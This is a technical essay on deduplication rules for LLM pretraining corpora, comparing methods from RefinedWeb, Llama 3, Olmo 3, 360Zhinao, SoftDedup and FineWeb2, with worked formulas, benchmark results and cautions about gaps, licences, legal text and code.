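Deduplication with suffix arrays often removes every copy of a repeated passage. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes doing this, although its earlier search for near-duplicate documents had kept one of each. The 52-word preamble to the US Constitution is long enough to match, so it would be removed from every page in any shard that had at least two copies of it. The developers also considered a harsher option, which drops a whole document if repeats make up more than 20% of it. That rule would drop a 1,000-character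 article containing a repeated 250-character quotation, including its 750 characters of original text.

*Olmo 3* uses a program that removes some unrepeated text to avoid leaving scraps between deleted passages. The program marks every passage of 500 bytes or more that occurs at least twice in a shard. If a stretch of text begins and ends with marked passages, and they make up at least 80% of it, the program removes the whole stretch. For example, suppose a page footer has 600 repeated bytes, then 120 bytes with a user's name and the date, then 700 more repeated bytes. Repeats make up 92% of the footer, so the program removes all of it. If the middle part had 400 bytes, repeats would make up only 76%, and the program would remove the two repeated passages and leave the middle.

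According to the paper's main text, at least one copy of each repeated passage stays in the corpus, but the appendix describes deleting every occurrence. A passage with two copies would therefore either lose one or disappear.

### Which copy stays

A rule that keeps only some copies must also choose which ones. For whole documents, several corpus builders keep the newest. *Olmo 3* keeps the version with the latest crawl date, and so does *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024). The newest copy is less likely to contain outdated facts, but keeping it shifts the corpus towards recent pages. In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained after deduplication.

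Wang and colleagues sort the copies of a sentence by document number and keep the first ones, so the order of the sources also matters for sentences. If edited sources come first, this method keeps the sentences of a famous speech in a book of speeches and removes them from a page of quotations.

### Frequency limits

A frequency limit removes only lines that appear more than a set number of times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers split their web text into buckets of 30 million documents and removed lines that appeared more than six times in a bucket. The wording suggests that they removed every copy of such a line, including the first six.

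The effect on a whole corpus depends on the number of buckets. Suppose a corpus of 3 billion documents is split into 100 buckets, and the copies of each line fall into them at random. A line with 100 copies averages one per bucket and almost always survives intact. A line with 600 copies averages six per bucket and loses about 55% of them. A line with 2,000 copies disappears. The limit of six per bucket therefore works like a limit of about 600 for the corpus, except that lines with close to 600 copies lose only some of them.

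When Meta's team read what the rule removed, they found menus and cookie warnings but also common high-quality text. They kept the rule because their tests showed strong improvements, though they give no scores for this step. The rule also misses junk that repeats many times within one document but appears on no other page, such as a long error log, so the team needed a separate filter for it.

*LP Data Pipeline* (2024) proposes grouping documents by web domain instead of at random. If a menu appears on 50 pages of one site, 100 random buckets would hold an average of half a copy each, far below Meta's limit. Grouping by domain puts all 50 copies together, so a program can find them. It also needs fewer computing resources, because the groups are small. But it cannot find a notice that appears once on each of 10,000 sites, so finding both kinds of boilerplate would require counting over the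 whole corpus.

### Keeping more copies of rarer text

Some rules vary the number of copies kept according to how many there are. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, describes keeping the square root of the number of copies of each repeated sentence in the training text. This rule keeps 10 copies of a sentence that appears 100 times, and it would keep about 1,340 of the 1.8 million copies of OSCAR's forum notice.

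Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that is gentle with rare repeats and severe with common ones. They started from the chance, described earlier, that a copy has no twin in its own random shard, which already behaves this way. Multiplying it by the number of copies, C, gives

g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

In this rule, N is now a setting rather than the number of shards, and a larger N keeps more copies. The team considered values from 20 to 100 and chose 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97.

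They also wanted to keep fewer copies of long sentences, since long repeats are more often templates or copied passages. For a sentence of L characters, they use a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the length approaches 512 characters:

α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/512).

The number of copies to keep is then

T(C, L) = 1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L), rounded up.

For a 128-character sentence with ten copies, g is 10 × 0.97^9 = 7.60 and the length factor is 1 − 128/512 = 0.75. T is then 1 + 6.60 × 0.75 = 5.95, which rounds up to 6. The table gives the results for other counts and lengths.

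| Copies in the corpus | 32 characters | 128 characters | 384 characters | 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the rule rounds up, it keeps both copies of any sentence under 512 characters that occurs twice. Most sentences are much shorter than that, so the rule rarely removes a duplicate from a pair. The number kept peaks at 33 copies and then falls, and from 170 copies upwards the rule keeps one copy of every sentence.

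The program can keep more than T copies of a sentence. If the cut-off falls between copies in the same document, it keeps all of that document's copies, which protects a song's chorus. It also deletes a surplus sentence only if that sentence and any neighbouring surplus sentences total at least 100 characters, so a lone "Subscribe to our newsletter" in the middle of an article stays.

The next table compares four rules for a 128-character sentence on its own line. The figures for Meta's rule assume 100 random buckets.

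| Copies in the corpus | Keep one | Meta's limit | Square root | T(C, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 33 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 | about 197 | 14 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The rules differ most on sentences with 30 to a few hundred copies, so reading a sample helps most in that range.

T(C, L) depends on the absolute number of copies, so it is sensitive to corpus size. If a builder doubles the corpus and a sentence's count rises from 100 to 200, the number kept falls from four to one, although the sentence is no more common than before. Meta's limit largely avoids this problem because it is a rate, about one copy per five million documents. Anyone who uses N = 100/3 for a much larger or smaller corpus should therefore choose N again from samples.

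### What the training tests showed

Wang and colleagues tested their rule on FineWeb-Edu. They trained a separate model on each version of the corpus for 294.9 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Processing of FineWeb-Edu | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.89 |
| Document deduplication only | 51.51 |
| Document deduplication, then one copy of each repeat | 52.14 |
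| Document deduplication, then suffix arrays within shards | 52.79 |
| Document deduplication, then T(C, L) | 52.90 |
| T(C, L) only | 52.92 |

The new rule's lead over suffix arrays, 0.11 or 0.13 points, is too small to distinguish from noise. The team reports no repeat runs or error bars, but the number of test questions gives a lower limit on the noise. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, a model that answers a third correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which contributes a standard error of about 0.16 points to the average over all eight tests. When T(C, L) is used alone, its lead comes entirely from GSM8K, and suffix arrays are 0.23 points ahead on the average of the other seven tests.

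The 0.76-point gap between keeping one copy and using T(C, L) after document deduplication is more convincing. About 0.48 of it comes from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where keeping one copy scored 24.32 and the new rule scored 28.14. With several thousand questions, a difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, though another training run might have given a different score. The team treats the comparison as evidence for varying the number of copies, but their description of the keep-one version does not mention the 100-character minimum for deletions, so part of the gap may come from the new rule leaving fewer holes in the text.

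All four models trained without some of the repeated passages scored better than the two trained with all of them. If removal made no difference, those four would take the top four places only one time in 15. This is moderate evidence that removing repeated passages helps, and weak evidence about which removal rule to use.

The experiment was also too short to test what happens to rare repeats. The models were trained on 4.7% of the unprocessed corpus and 29% of the corpus after document deduplication. If the training text was a random sample, a sentence that occurred twice in the deduplicated corpus had only about a 9% chance of having both copies included. So for such sentences it hardly mattered whether the rule kept one copy or two. A run on the whole corpus would be a better test.

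The small sample may also explain why document deduplication alone lowered the score. In a 4.7% sample, a page with six copies is about five times as likely to appear at least once as a page with one copy. The sample from the unprocessed corpus therefore included more of the pages with many copies, and Fang and colleagues found those pages to be better than average. T(C, L) used alone also favours such pages. It keeps five of the six copies of a 128-character sentence, so five of the six captures would stay nearly complete.

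Wang's team ran a second experiment on web pages that contain code. Their rule removed 10.6% of a 561.5-billion-token corpus and raised the average score on five tests from 37.98 to 41.40. Scores rose by 1.7 to 5.5 points on every test, a much stronger result than the one on FineWeb-Edu. The experiment shows that removing repeats from these pages helped, but it compared the rule only with leaving the corpus unprocessed, so it doesn't show whether this rule is better than another.

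Qihoo 360's results are noisier. Removing repeated sentences raised the average score on the company's own tests from 20.57 to 21.21 but lowered it on a public suite, OpenCompass, from 33.80 to 32.94. The team trusted its own tests more because it had found OpenCompass unstable for small models. It also tried deleting different fractions of each group of identical paragraphs. Scores on its own tests were 21.00 with no deletion, 20.27 with 10%, 21.70 with 20%, 23.17 with 30%, 22.51 with 40% and 22.45 with 50%. The dip at 10% suggests that these scores vary by chance by several tenths of a point or more, so 30% is only a rough estimate of the best fraction to delete.

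A builder can measure this noise by training two models on the same corpus with different random seeds. If their scores differ by half a point, a gap of 0.1 between two rules is not good evidence that one is better. The choice of tests also matters. *FineWeb2* examined 197 tests in nine languages and kept 84, looking for tests on which small models score better than chance early on, improve steadily and rank in a consistent order. *Olmo 3* averages over groups of related tasks, adds questions to noisy tests and drops some tests. If two rules still score the same, the builder can choose by cost, by how much the model memorises, or by how well the documents read.

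### Changing the weights instead of deleting

Builders can also reduce repetition by keeping every document but training less often on those with common wording. In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on the corpus to predict each token from the three before it, and scored each document by the average probability of its tokens. They sorted the documents by score into 20 equal groups and sampled the least common group about ten times as often as the most common.

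They tested the method with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 40 billion tokens of web text.

| Training data | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 36.78 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 37.38 |
| Original corpus, reweighted | 38.55 |

Reweighting the data improved results on every test. It also helped on two corpora whose builders had already removed near-duplicates, where models reached the same perplexity in 26% to 39% fewer training steps. This suggests that the method does more than correct for duplicates. Its score measures how predictable a document's wording is, so an original article written in plain, familiar phrases loses weight along with copied pages. On two tests of factual questions, removing near-duplicates gave much larger gains than reweighting did.

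Other corpus builders remove all the copies and then repeat chosen documents. The developers of TxT360, the web corpus behind *K2-V2*, originally chose the number of repeats by hand. According to *FineWeb2*, they used three repeats for documents with two to five near-duplicates and ten for those with over a thousand. *FineWeb2* argues that these cut-offs would not suit a smaller corpus, which has smaller clusters of near-duplicates. It also finds that the documents with the most copies tend to be low-quality, so a scheme like this tends to repeat poor documents the most.

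FineWeb2 uses the results of its quality filters to decide how many times each document should appear. For each cluster size, it calculates the share of documents that the filters removed. This share was usually highest for documents with one copy or a great many, and lowest for those in between. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so its documents appear ten times. Any size with a higher removal rate than the corpus as a whole gets a weight of 1, and the others fall in between. Suppose the filters removed 60% of all documents, 50% of those with three copies, and 40% of those with eight, the lowest rate for any size. Documents with eight copies would appear ten times, and documents with three copies would appear five or six times. This weighting generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

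The K2-V2 developers now recommend repeating documents according to quality, and suggest the number of years a page stays online as a simple measure of it. *Olmo 3* uses a quality classifier to discard the worst 40% of documents within each of 24 subjects and repeat the better ones up to seven times. In a test, 1-billion-parameter models trained on this mix predicted question-answering, mathematics and code text better than models trained on only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of documents.

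All these methods work on documents. A corpus builder could do something similar for sentences by leaving each repeated sentence in place, which avoids gaps in the text, and giving its tokens less weight in the loss. The sentence would still serve as context, but the model would learn less from predicting it. He et al. did not test this.

### Gaps, bylines and licences

Deleting a sentence, unlike deleting a whole document, leaves a gap in the text that remains. For example, a document might contain this passage: "The judge read out the clause. 'The tenant shall keep the garden in good order.' She said it was too vague to enforce." If the clause also appears in thousands of leases and the only copy kept is in one of them, the reader of this passage can no longer tell what was too vague. Wang's 100-character minimum would keep the clause here, because it has only 47 characters and the sentences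 around it are original.

Substring matching can leave the opposite kind of damage, a few stray words from a deleted passage. The *MAP-Neo* team (2024) decided against it for this reason when building their Chinese and English model. Their web text extractor often lost a word or two, and the same content often appeared several times on one page. If one copy of a paragraph has lost a word in the middle, the search finds two matching passages and can delete both from the complete copy, leaving only the word between them. The team instead removed similar lines, which tolerates small differences and deletes whole lines.

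Deletion can also remove licences and, as Lee and colleagues warned, credits. The Dolma team's example of a repeated paragraph is the byline under every article by one author. Copyright and licence statements are among the most common repeats in Wang's samples, so T(C, L) would usually leave one copy of each. This can be a problem for software, since the MIT licence, for example, requires copies of the code to include the notice. A builder can avoid the loss by saving each document's author and licence in a separate field before deleting anything. The log from step 5 also lets the builder restore text if a rule turns out to be too strict.

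Rereading deduplicated documents works best when they are sorted by how much text they lost. Pages that lost nearly everything were usually boilerplate, so what remains can be dropped too. RefinedWeb drops documents with fewer than 20 non-duplicated characters left, which is a very low cut-off, and a corpus builder might prefer to drop anything shorter than a paragraph. The worst damage is usually in documents that lost between a tenth and a half of their text, because those are often real articles with passages missing.

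### Sources that need their own rule

A source may be highly repetitive because it is full of junk or because its writers repeat themselves for good reason. Legal text is the clearest example of the second. The standard closing sentence of an EU regulation has 94 characters and thousands of copies. The 100-character minimum would protect it if it stood alone, but it usually follows the standard sentence on when the regulation enters into force, and together they are long enough for T(C, L) to delete all but one copy. After cleaning, almost every regulation in the corpus would lack its final provisions, and a model trained on it might learn to draft regulations without them. Wang's team tested only web pages, so their results don't show how much this would hurt.

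Exempting legal text from sentence deduplication has little effect on a corpus like ModernELECTRA's, where law makes up only 2.2% of the total. The builder should still remove duplicate documents within the legal source, including successive consolidated versions of the same act.

Code needs protection from rules that delete repeated sentences or lines, because programs consist largely of such lines. A line with only a closing bracket may occur billions of times, but deleting it stops the program from running. Wang's team keeps or deletes each block of code whole. Their program finds blocks by looking for matching curly brackets or for the markers that Markdown, a plain-text formatting system, puts around code. Python doesn't mark blocks with curly brackets, so Python code that a web page displays without the Markdown markers could still lose lines. A corpus builder with many such pages would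 do better to detect code with a classifier and exempt it from the rules.

Dictionaries repeat usage labels and encyclopaedias repeat headings, and removing these makes the entries harder to read. But where a program has generated most of the articles, as in Serbian Wikipedia, sentence rules are too weak because the names and numbers differ from one article to the next. Removing whole templated articles, as Škorić and Palma did, suits that case better.

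A separate rule for a source is justified when three checks agree. The source's surplus share should be several times that of the rest of the corpus, the sample from its common bands should be mostly text that belongs in the documents, and the reread documents should make less sense after deletion. If the sample is mostly menus and notices, the general rule is working as intended, and the high surplus share is a reason to apply it. Corpus builders often process sources separately anyway. *K2-V2* processed court opinions, patents, Wikipedia and several other collections with their own filters and deduplication. *Olmo 3* used different settings to remove near-duplicates from scientific PDFs than from web pages, and this cut the PDF collection by only 2.3%.
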